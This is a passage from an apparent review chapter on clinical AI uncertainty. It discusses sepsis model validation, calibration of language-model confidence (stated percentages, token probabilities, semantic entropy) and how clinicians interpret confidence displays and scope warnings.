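The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a tool that disappointed in use. The American software company Epic built it into its patient records system to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hekler and Buettner note that the model needed no regulatory review before hospitals started using it. The first version applied the same fixed weights everywhere. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests found AUCs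 from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement on the worst results for the first version. But performance still varied widely between institutions, and staff received a great many alerts, most of them false or of little use in finding sepsis. The study advises each hospital to validate the model locally. Local training helped the model rank patients by risk, but an AUC of 0.92 doesn't show that 30% of patients given a 30% risk develop sepsis.

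### A probability, an interval or a set

Which form of confidence to produce depends on the decision it has to support. The table assumes that each has passed its local checks.

| Form | Example (invented tool) | Decision it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability | Pneumonia: 22% | Whether to treat, given the harms and benefits | How much the figure might change with more data |
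| Interval around the probability | Pneumonia: 15–31% | Whether to act now or find out more | Which test would help |
| Prediction set | Pneumonia or heart failure | Which diagnoses to investigate next | Which of them is likelier |

A single probability is enough when the doctor can compare it with a threshold. In the simplest case, treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease exceeds harm ÷ (harm + benefit), where "harm" is the harm of treating a patient without the disease and "benefit" is the benefit of treating a patient who has it. If antibiotics do four times as much good to a patient with pneumonia as they do harm to one without, the threshold is 20%. Probabilities of 70% and 22% both exceed that threshold, the first by far and the second barely. Correcting for prevalence therefore matters even when the tool's yes-or-no output stays the same.

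The figure also has to refer to a definite event. Gray and colleagues describe a tool that gave a patient a 31% risk of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. That could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that she has it for 31% of the time she is asleep. Developers have to decide which of these the figure means before they can check its calibration.

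An interval helps when it lies clearly on one side of the threshold or clearly spans it. Gray and colleagues contrast an interval of 29% to 33%, which suggests a stable result, with one of 5% to 95%, which should stop anyone from relying on the tool. With a threshold of 20%, the narrow interval supports treatment and the wide one supports another test. They found very few deployed tools that provided intervals. A hospital can count how often prediction sets contain the right diagnosis, but it can't check an interval around a probability as directly, because it can observe whether a patient has the disease but not her true probability of having it.

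Prediction sets are most useful when there are many possible diagnoses and different ones call for different tests. A set containing pneumonia and heart failure might lead a doctor to order a blood test that helps distinguish them. But she can't safely rule out a collapsed lung segment just because it isn't in the set. The sets are allowed to omit the true diagnosis in one case out of ten, and they may omit it more often when it is a rare or dangerous disease. If missing a particular disease would be serious, the developers should calibrate a separate cut-off for it using patients who have it, or the tool should show the disease's probability alongside the set.

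## Getting a usable confidence level from language models

The repairs described so far all start from a classifier, which scores each diagnosis on a fixed list. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have no such list. They write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to every possible next token. A doctor wants to know whether the diagnosis is right, but these probabilities only describe the wording of the sentence that contains it.

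Doctors use these models anyway. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, and the most common use was to suggest possible diagnoses. Most relied on free tools on their own devices. Several said they found fluent, plausible answers persuasive, and one pointed out that it takes some knowledge to notice an error.

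Suppose the developers of the invented pneumonia tool add a language model that reads the notes and the X-ray and names the likeliest diagnosis in a sentence. The probability of the whole sentence is a product:

P(sentence) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

If a model has six ways of writing "pneumonia" and gives each a probability of 15%, no sentence gets more than 15%, although 90% of its answers mean pneumonia. Longer sentences score lower because each extra token multiplies the sentence's probability by another number below 1.

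*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signals of a model's confidence: token probabilities, confidence the model states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. One of these can be well calibrated while another is not. The paper also reviews the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds no calibration results in any of them. A hospital therefore has to choose a signal and test its calibration itself.

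### Asking for a percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, which takes one extra question and no special access. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching site, where human users averaged 57%. Three models appear in both studies.

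| Model | Exam questions: right | Exam questions: ECE | Ultrasound cases: right | Ultrasound cases: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 6 points | 49% | 34 points |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 6 points | 67% | 18 points |
| GPT-4o (older) | 86% | 13 points | 44% | 47 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90% | 9 points | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 74% | 21 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best calibration of the six models on exam questions, but its stated confidence was far off on ultrasound. The exact size of the change is uncertain because the two teams worded their requests differently and 94 cases is a small sample. Still, a hospital can't apply a calibration figure from exam questions to scans.

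Calibration also varied within the exam, from an average ECE of 4 points on skin questions to 14 on social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance accounts for part of every gap. A model that always states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 10 points because its stated confidence is too low. Boie and colleagues are therefore mistaken to infer from an ECE of 10 points that at least one answer in ten is confidently wrong.

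A model's stated confidence sometimes varies little from case to case. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini on 318 patients' own photographs of skin conditions. The models had to diagnose each condition and rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Their average rating for the first-choice diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2, with little spread, and the ratings correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.18) with how sure dermatologists were about the same cases. A rule that referred low-rated cases to a doctor would therefore miss most of the cases that dermatologists found hard. The study used dermatologists' opinions rather than confirmed diagnoses for comparison, and all three models were low- or mid-priced.

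Newer models may do better. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test of stated confidence, Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 7 points and Opus 4.5 had 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 20, but the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 34. Developers have released more models since these tests, so a hospital needs to repeat the measurement on the one it buys.

Rewording the request for a confidence percentage is unlikely to fix poor calibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared several prompts on questions about medical images, using small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. No prompting strategy consistently improved calibration, and most variants of the request for a percentage didn't help.

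### Reading the token probabilities

If the provider releases token probabilities, developers can get a confidence level from a single run. This works best when the answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight measures of uncertainty on 1,680 questions about medical images, using 12 models, mostly open-weight. The probability of the chosen letter was among the best measures at separating right from wrong answers for 11 of the 12 models, but its AUC never exceeded 0.72. It could also be badly calibrated. MedGemma-4B was right 37% of the time, and this measure had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 56 points.

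The same overconfidence appears outside medicine. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a language model had to pick the puzzle piece that a person described. Its token probabilities averaged 97%, but it picked the right piece only 53% of the time. When the researchers asked separately for a probability for each candidate piece, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 44 points to 15. One plausible reason for the overconfidence is that once a model has written several sentences in favour of pneumonia in a diagnostic explanation, the word "pneumonia" is almost certain to come next. Its probability then measures how well the answer fits the preceding text, which may be wrong.

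### Counting meanings

Another method is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which can be checked with the same model or a second one.

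Suppose the invented tool's language model answers ten times about the 60-year-old man with the cough:

| Meaning | Wordings (number of answers) | Share, p | −p × log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | "Pneumonia" (3), "This is pneumonia" (2), "Most likely pneumonia" (1), "Right lower lobe pneumonia" (1) | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Heart failure | "Heart failure" (1), "Cardiac failure" (1) | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Collapsed lung segment | "Collapsed segment, right lower lobe" (1) | 0.1 | 0.33 |

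The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 1.16 bits. For ten answers, it can range from 0, if they all have the same meaning, to 3.32, if each has a different meaning. If the developers counted wordings instead of meanings, the entropy would be 2.65 bits, and the model would look much less certain than it is.

This version uses only the counts, so it works even when a provider releases only text. The full version weights each answer by its token probabilities, but the gain is negligible. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), the two versions had AUCs of 0.842 and 0.840 for a small model, Gemma-7B, on biomedical questions.

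Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement. "Right lower lobe pneumonia" implies "pneumonia", but the reverse isn't true, so the strict rule counts them as separate meanings and the entropy rises to 1.57 bits. A doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics would still treat them as the same answer. Developers should base the grouping rule on the decision the doctor has to make and have clinicians check a sample of the groups.

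Lists of possible diagnoses are harder to score. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) pools the diagnoses from all the lists and computes the entropy of the pool. By that formula, ten identical lists of three diagnoses would have an entropy well above zero, even though they agree completely.

Like an ensemble, the method misses any error that comes up every time. Developers can also produce an entropy of zero by accident if they set the sampling temperature (the same constant T as in temperature scaling) very low, because the model then writes nearly the same answer each time. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), a system built on GPT-5.5 gave the same diagnosis in all 500 repetitions for each of two cases. But the researchers had fixed the system's conclusion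 beforehand and repeated only the step that writes the answer, so the agreement is no evidence that the diagnosis was right.

Even with sensible settings, ten answers are a small sample, so the model might sometimes answer differently even if all ten agree.

### Fewer answers, easier questions

In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) used the count to withhold answers. GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 706 questions about medical images 15 times each and was right on 51.7% of them. When the researchers kept only the questions with an entropy below about 1 bit, 334 remained, and the model was right on 76.3% of those.

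Most of that gain came from the kinds of question the filter kept. Simple questions about the type of scan, the viewing plane or the organ made up 53% of the full set but 88% of those the filter kept. If it had kept the same number in each category but picked them at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 69%. The filter would have been little help to a doctor who wanted a diagnosis, because it kept only 11 of the 125 questions about what was abnormal in the image, and GPT-4o got four of those right.

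Han and colleagues tested agreement among repeated answers from newer models, using 20 answers per ultrasound case. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of answers that agreed had an AUC of 0.79, whereas the confidence stated with the first answer was no better than chance (0.53). The two measures were about equal for GPT-5, and stated confidence was slightly better for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also multiplied the share of answers that agreed by their average stated confidence. For example, if seven in ten answers are pneumonia and their average stated confidence is 90%, the combined score is 63%. This score had the highest AUC for Gemini 3 Pro (0.83) and GPT-5 (0.77), but the researchers devised it on the same 94 cases, so it needs testing on others.

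Asking a model the same question repeatedly is slow. GPT-5 took 71 seconds to answer once about a case, 16 minutes to answer ten times and 29 minutes to answer 20 times. Running the requests in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. About ten answers were enough for stable results.

### Training a separate estimator

Developers can also train a second, small model to predict whether a language model's answers are right. Farquhar and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the language model's internal values, using questions with known answers. It worked on questions like those in its training set but did worse on other kinds. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, all from 2024 or earlier, its AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy.

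A related approach retrains the language model itself to state more accurate confidence percentages. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) retrained two small models and cut calibration error by at least 60% on three sets of medical image questions, without making the answers less accurate. Part of the training compared the model's behaviour with and without the image, and with intact and damaged text, to detect when it was answering from the text alone.

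| Method | Access needed | Cost per patient | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Text only | One short extra question | May hardly vary between cases |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider | One run | Depends on wording; often close to 100% |
| Agreement in meaning | Text only | About ten runs, plus the grouping | Misses repeated errors |
| Trained estimator | Internal values and cases with known diagnoses | Little after training | Gets worse on unfamiliar questions |

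None of these gives a calibrated probability by itself. If seven in ten of the invented model's answers are pneumonia, the chance that the man has pneumonia might be 50% or 85%. The developers have to measure how often such answers are right in patients with known diagnoses, as they would for a classifier.

### Hedges in the right places

Most users never see these figures and judge the answer by its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 members of the public answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now outdated, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers who saw the ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made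 readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

The researchers then had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers adjusted their estimates accordingly. When the analysis included only the answers whose opening matched the model's internal probability, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't improve, because they lacked the knowledge to correct the model. A doctor who can examine the patient or order a test might make more use of the warning, but this experiment can't settle that.

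Hedges need to appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong. In a study of 210 people by Poelitz and colleagues, participants who saw only the model's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong puzzle moves. When the messages described each move precisely and hedged the moves that the researchers knew to be wrong, participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. A working system doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. When the researchers placed the hedges using the model's own uncertainty, which barely separated right moves from wrong ones (an AUC of about 0.55), participants deferred to the hedges but made no better decisions. Developers of a clinical tool should therefore measure how well its uncertainty signal detects errors before they put that signal into words.

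Marking the doubtful parts of an answer seems more useful than giving a single confidence score, because a doctor could check just those parts. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on four of them. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on doubtful words.

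Shading words to show confidence raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, on wrong answers as well as right ones. Giving a confidence figure for each step reduced checking, with participants opening the model's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without confidence information. A single figure for the whole answer had neither effect, though it made people less sure of their own answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups and did not differ significantly. Each format used a different method of estimating confidence and a different display, so the level of detail may not explain the results. But developers have no reason from this experiment to expect more detailed confidence information to make users more careful.

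### Reasons written after the answer

A language model can also write what reads like an explanation and a scope statement, but this text may have no connection with what produced the answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, the software first picked the option with the highest probability and then asked the model to explain it, so the explanation can't have led to the choice. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it writes whatever text best fits that answer, so the explanation sounds confident even when the answer's probability was low.

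Stated percentages can similarly depend on factors that have no bearing on whether the patient has pneumonia. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user supplies the same answer.

If the model writes its reasons first, those reasons may influence the answer, but the developers still have to test this. Suppose the invented tool's model writes "pneumonia, because of the dense patch in the right lower lobe". The developers can cover the patch and ask again, as in the hiding test for heat maps. If the diagnosis and the confidence stay the same, the patch wasn't the basis for either.

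The same goes for stated limits. A model can generate "I may be less reliable in children" even if nobody has tested it on children. Developers can compare error rates between answers with and without the caveat. If the caveat appears on every answer, or the error rates are equal, they should remove it.

Fazla and colleagues replaced the right option in each question with "None of the options is correct", so the model had to recognise that no listed diagnosis fitted. Accuracy fell sharply, but the measures of uncertainty barely changed. Doctors risk the same failure when they ask a model to choose between pneumonia and heart failure for a patient who has neither. More encouragingly, answers that were already uncertain on the original question were the most likely to change. A high uncertainty score is therefore a reason to check an answer, but a low one doesn't show that the case is within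 scope.

### Scope for a general-purpose model

The invented X-ray classifier has a natural scope because its developers tested one task on one group of patients, but a general-purpose model will answer questions about anyone. Its provider may publish exam scores, but those don't cover any defined group of patients, and the difference between the exam and ultrasound results shows how poorly exam scores predict performance on other tasks.

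A hospital can instead validate one use of the model. The statement then has to fix everything that could change the result, including the model version, the instructions it receives and the number of answers it gives. For the invented tool, it might read:

> This tool uses model version 3.2 with instruction set 4 and generates ten answers per patient. It names the most likely diagnosis for an adult in the emergency department, based on their notes and X-ray. In 600 patients at three hospitals, it was right in 480 (80%; 95% interval 77–83%). When at least nine answers agreed, it was right in 324 of 360 patients (90%; 86–93%). When fewer agreed, it was right in 156 of 240 (65%; 59–71%). Nobody has tested it in patients under 18, on treatment questions or with any other model version.

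Because the provider controls the version, the hospital should ask for a fixed one and for notice before it changes.

Most of the earlier checks for out-of-scope patients still work, since ordinary software can read the patient's age and block the request before it reaches the model. Measuring a patient's distance from the training data is harder because providers rarely release that data. The hospital could instead measure the distance from its own 600 validation patients, which better matches the scope statement.

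None of this is available to a trainee who types the case into a free chatbot on a phone. The trainees in Dreher and colleagues' study also asked about drug doses. The chatbot would answer those questions just as fluently whether or not anyone had tested it on doses.

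## How clinicians read and use these statements, and how to display them

A clinician who sees a confidence figure or a warning about scope can look at the image again, order a test, ask a colleague or ignore the system. In interviews, clinicians describe how they choose among these options, but they may act differently on a busy shift.

### What clinicians do with the output

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists and 10 AI specialists in Thailand. The radiologists read about 31 chest X-rays a day and had used AI for four years. Several described the same routine of reading the X-ray, forming a preliminary diagnosis, opening the AI's output, and going back to the X-ray to compare. If the AI has marked something else, they check that spot. If it agrees with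 them, they move on, so nothing prompts a second look when the radiologist and the software have made the same mistake.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues showed seven intensive care doctors and seven intensive care nurses in Australia a prototype that predicts when a patient will get worse. Twelve of the 14 said an alert should prompt them to review the patient and weigh the alert against everything else they knew. One junior doctor warned that such outputs become "bargaining chips" when teams disagree, because people trust data over a colleague's intuition. If so, a confidence figure could sway people who never examined the patient.

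Other clinicians use AI as a second opinion. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a study of melanoma diagnosis, highly experienced clinicians opened the AI when they were still unsure after using their own judgement. Some compared it to a colleague with more expertise and others to one with less, so a stated confidence of 70% would presumably carry more weight with the first group. Doctors followed a similar pattern in *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection*, consulting the AI for 97% of the lesions that were hardest to see and 86% of the most obvious ones. When they didn't consult it, they rated their own confidence at 4.7 out of 5 on average.

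Doctors who are unsure of their own reading of an X-ray may not act on the AI. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* found that doctors who were used to acting on their own reading valued the AI because it sped up care. Those who were less sure preferred to wait for the radiologist's report, and one feared the legal consequences if both she and the AI were wrong. The developers of the hypothetical pneumonia tool need to know whether doctors in their emergency departments are prepared to act before the report arrives, since the tool is useful only to those who are.

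Some clinicians want the system to indicate when it has no good answer. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, interviewed 11 doctors in Belgium, five of them radiologists. One radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." It gives an answer even when a doctor would keep several possibilities open. The doctors expected AI to be most valuable in these uncertain cases, but they also trusted it least there. In interviews by Health Education England, some clinicians wanted either a decisive answer or none, while others always wanted more information.

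### What deployed tools show

Few tools report uncertainty in this way. Gray and colleagues reviewed 130 deployed tools and found only one whose developers had tested how an explicit "unsure" output affected decisions. The reviewers searched three databases for papers published through March 2024 and counted a tool as deployed if clinicians used it, researchers had validated it in practice, or its makers had put it online.

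Ninety of the tools expressed uncertainty, usually as a probability alone. Six gave frequencies, such as 10 in 100, and six gave an interval around a probability or a score. A few drew icon arrays, which are grids of small figures with the affected share coloured in.

Many tools also sorted patients into levels such as "low risk" and "high risk", but only 35 papers explained how the tool assigned them, and 17 of those used arbitrary cut-offs. One tool called anything below 50% low risk and anything above 75% high risk. Under that rule, the invented tool would label a 45% probability of pneumonia "low risk", although treatment was worthwhile above 20% in the earlier example. A doctor who read only the label might send the patient home.

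### What clinicians want in the documentation

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Each participant saw three descriptions of the same model: a model card, a "Model Facts" sheet based on the fact boxes for medicines, and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for research papers. Participants liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most. But everyone saw the documents in the same order, and all the clinicians worked at academic or specialist centres, so the ranking is weak evidence and less useful than the reasons participants gave for it.

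The clinicians wanted specific limits. One gave the example of a model that doesn't apply in pregnancy or to patients with a body mass index over 30. Another asked whether a model trained only on cancer patients at one stage of lymph node spread would also apply to a patient at the next stage. The AI experts found the sections on limits in these documents too vague, and admitted that developers with no clinical background struggle to judge which limits matter.

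Clinicians also wanted measures that show when an output is good enough to act on, which an AUC does not show. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still be poor if its balance of missed cases and false alarms is wrong for the clinical question.

The third request was for layers, with a short summary inside the clinical software and details on demand. Several clinicians said that they or their colleagues had no time to read more. (US regulators make a similar claim about model cards, which they say users rarely open.)

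The AI experts thought the safest way to enforce the limits was for the software to block out-of-scope patients, but some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves. One clinician argued that a 72-year-old can be fitter than someone in their sixties. That is a good argument against a strict age limit for a treatment, but it doesn't apply to the invented tool, because a five-year-old's fitness doesn't affect whether the tool misreads his thymus.

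Clinicians can be right to overrule a system on unusual patients. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones break easily. At least five of the radiologists disagreed with the software in 86 cases, and they were right in 76. But they could see the evidence on the X-ray, and a single emergency doctor doesn't have a majority of colleagues to confirm her judgment. A sensible compromise is to block the tool for patient groups in which nobody has tested it, such as children for a tool tested only on adults, and to show a warning for groups in which the tests were small.

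### Does telling clinicians about limits change what they do?

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested two tutorials on an AI system that finds lung nodules on CT scans and classifies them as benign or malignant. The participants were 20 doctors from seven Dutch hospitals, nearly all radiologists or trainee radiologists. Both tutorials used three scans to show what the system did well, what it missed and where it raised false alarms, and one also included a quiz with feedback. Each doctor then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the AI's output.

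The doctors' average score on an 11-question test about the system rose from 5.7 to 8.6 after the tutorial. The two versions did not differ significantly in test results or in how often doctors revised an assessment. Across 140 assessments, doctors changed the number of nodules in 27, the estimated probability of cancer in 32 and the follow-up advice in 12. Assessments with correct follow-up advice rose from 94 to 100.

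The study shows that teaching doctors the AI's limits improves their knowledge of those limits, but it can't show whether the teaching changes their behaviour, because all the doctors had the tutorial. A better test would compare how many of the AI's false alarms doctors reject with and without the tutorial. Using the system also raised the doctors' confidence more often than it improved their advice. They became surer of their follow-up advice in 22 assessments, while their advice changed from wrong to right in seven and from right to wrong in one.

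Half of the doctors also saw the features of each nodule, such as its size and edges. Their trust in the system fell during the seven scans, perhaps justifiably, and some pointed out that similar nodules had received different predictions.

A much larger survey found no significant effect of extra information. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, sampled 10,000 US family doctors and internists and stopped in January 2024, once 420 had taken part. The doctors read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They also read about a fictional tool called MedAssist that advised for or against a prescription or a referral. They were randomly assigned to read either five or ten sentences about the tool. The longer version added where developers had built and trained the tool, what data they had used,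 and its AUC.

On a five-point scale, the extra facts raised the doctors' agreement with "I am confident in this decision" by 0.14 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They changed ratings of whether MedAssist had increased the doctors' confidence or improved care by less than 0.05 points. The extra facts also made no significant difference to whether the doctors said they would prescribe or refer. Doctors with previous experience of AI rated the tool's contribution to care 0.35 points higher, but the researchers didn't assign that experience at random, so it may not be the cause.

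This result is evidence against adding background facts in the hope that doctors will use them, but it provides little evidence about specific warnings. The longer text, as summarized, gave doctors no reason to think the tool would fail for this patient, so they had no cause to change their decisions. The survey also measured opinions and intentions about an imaginary case with no right answer, so it couldn't measure appropriate reliance. Researchers could test a specific warning by showing half of the doctors the statement "tested on only ten pneumonias in patients with fibrosis" and counting how many of the invented tool's wrong outputs each group followed.

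### Can clinicians discover the limits by using the system?

Documents and tutorials seem to achieve little, and Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, give reasons to doubt that doctors will learn a system's weaknesses from experience instead. They recruited doctors online, had each of them treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and analysed the results of the 105 who passed attention checks. An AI label described 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

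The "highly sensitive" label did not predict how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its true effect was 50 points out of 100. But the doctors gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated its effect at about 70 points for the first group and 51 for the second.

The doctors' own treatment choices made the label look right. At those treatment rates, a doctor would see about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second, because more patients in the first group got the drug. To discover the error, she would have to compare only the treated patients, of whom about 70% recovered in each group (about 19 of 27 in one and 12 of 17 in the other).

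In a second experiment, with results from 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The doctors still gave average ratings of 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others. This time the number of recoveries didn't depend on the doctors' choices, so even the raw counts didn't support the label.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. In a hospital they would have had the patient's history and their own training. The experiments show that doctors can miss a contradiction between the label and the outcomes even when they see every outcome at once, which makes learning easier than it would be in an emergency department.

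Through years of daily use, the Thai radiologists learned which findings their software often got wrong. Some of its false alarms were easy to recognise, such as nipple shadows and heart monitor leads. Radiologists can see this kind of error on the X-ray itself, but a doctor whose patient has a missed pneumonia learns nothing from the error if the pneumonia shows up three days later at another hospital.

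Suppose the invented tool misses four in ten pneumonias in patients with lung fibrosis, and a doctor sees five such patients with pneumonia a year. She can expect two misses a year and may never hear about either. Even if she does, she can't tell whether they reflect a weakness in the tool or bad luck. The hospital can tell by pooling outcomes from all its doctors, and it should then share what it finds with them. A button for reporting errors, which the radiologists also wanted, would help with false alarms but would miss many of the cases that doctors sent home.

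### Percentages, words, colours and warnings

Developers can check a display by asking doctors what they think it means. The last column of this table lists answers that would reveal a misreading.

| Format | On the invented tool's screen | What speaks for it | Sign of a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Pneumonia: 60%" | Short, and easy to compare with a treatment threshold | "The tool is right 60% of the time" |
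| Frequency | "Of 100 patients with this result, 60 had pneumonia" | States what the figure counts | "That's the average, so it must hold for my patient too" |
| Verbal category | "Pneumonia: probable" | Quick to read under pressure | Two doctors give very different numbers for the same word |
| Colour | An amber bar | Visible at a glance | "Amber means a mild pneumonia" |
| Histogram | All patients' figures, with this patient's marked | Shows whether the figure is unusual | "Higher than 90% of patients, so 90% likely" |
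| Prediction set | "Pneumonia or heart failure" | Suggests which tests to order | "It can't be a collapsed lung" |
| Warning | "Not tested in patients with one lung" | Gives a reason not to rely on the figure | The doctor closes it and can't say what it was about |

Gray and colleagues favour frequencies because many people find them more intuitive than probabilities. One tool in their review used the sentence, "Today, in a group of 1000 people like me, 30 will have chlamydia". However, they warn that a frequency directs attention to the average patient rather than the patient the decision is about. They found no single best format, since much depends on how comfortable the reader is with numbers.

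Confidence labels can mislead when developers define them by the range of the system's own scores. In the lung nodule study, "high confidence" predictions of cancer were correct 38% of the time, while "low confidence" predictions that a nodule was benign were correct 94% of the time. Labels can also be ambiguous, as in Health Education England's example of a report that reads "diagnosis: pneumonia – low probability". A doctor can't tell whether the tool has detected pneumonia with low confidence or rated pneumonia as unlikely.

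Scores that aren't probabilities can be just as hard to interpret. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is a score enough?* that one mammography tool scores suspicion from 1 to 10 while another appears to use 0 to 100, and that a software update can change what a score of 3 means. They propose showing two error rates beside each score, calculated from the hospital's own past cases. In their example, 98% of the mammograms that score 0.2 or more are false alarms, and 0.24% of those that score below 0.2 come from women with cancer.

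This proposal is untested, and it could mislead because the first rate covers every score from the cut-off upwards. Suppose the invented tool's figures are calibrated, and the X-rays with a pneumonia figure of 60% or more have an average figure of 88%. The false alarm rate for that group is 12%, but for a patient at exactly 60% it is 40%. For a calibrated tool, it would be better to show how often patients with similar figures had the disease.

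Colour needs a legend because its meaning varies between tools. Gray and colleagues found one tool that used green for low risk and another that used greener shades for smaller errors. A pneumonia diagnosis made with high certainty would be red in the first and green in the second. Bernstein and colleagues add that about 8% of men of European descent are red-green colour-blind. Some of the intensive care staff asked for traffic-light colours, which can work if the screen also gives their meaning in words.

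A histogram is most useful for a number with no natural scale, such as an image's distance from the training data. A distance of 3.1 means nothing to a doctor on its own, but a histogram lets her see that it lies beyond nearly all the training images. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* similarly suggests showing a patient's uncertainty score beside the minimum, maximum and middle range from the training data. Rank is a poor substitute for the probability of disease itself. In a department where 5% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with a 22% probability of it could easily rank above nine in ten of the others and still probably not have it.

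The wording of a warning matters more than its format. Clinicians in the Dutch interviews expected colleagues to click away pop-ups and forget disclaimers. Health Education England describes a more useful warning, for a patient who has had part of a lung removed. The tool detects that the X-ray is unlike its training images and displays a warning to consider this result less reliable than usual. The doctor has some reason to read this warning because it appears only when it applies.

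### Before or after the doctor's own reading

Many of the Thai radiologists wanted to form their own impression before seeing the AI's output. They asked for a heat map they could switch on and off, over an image the same size as the original. Forming an impression first protects them from anchoring on the output and makes any disagreement with it visible. It also takes time, and one of the AI specialists objected that an extra click per X-ray adds up to 100 clicks over 100 X-rays.

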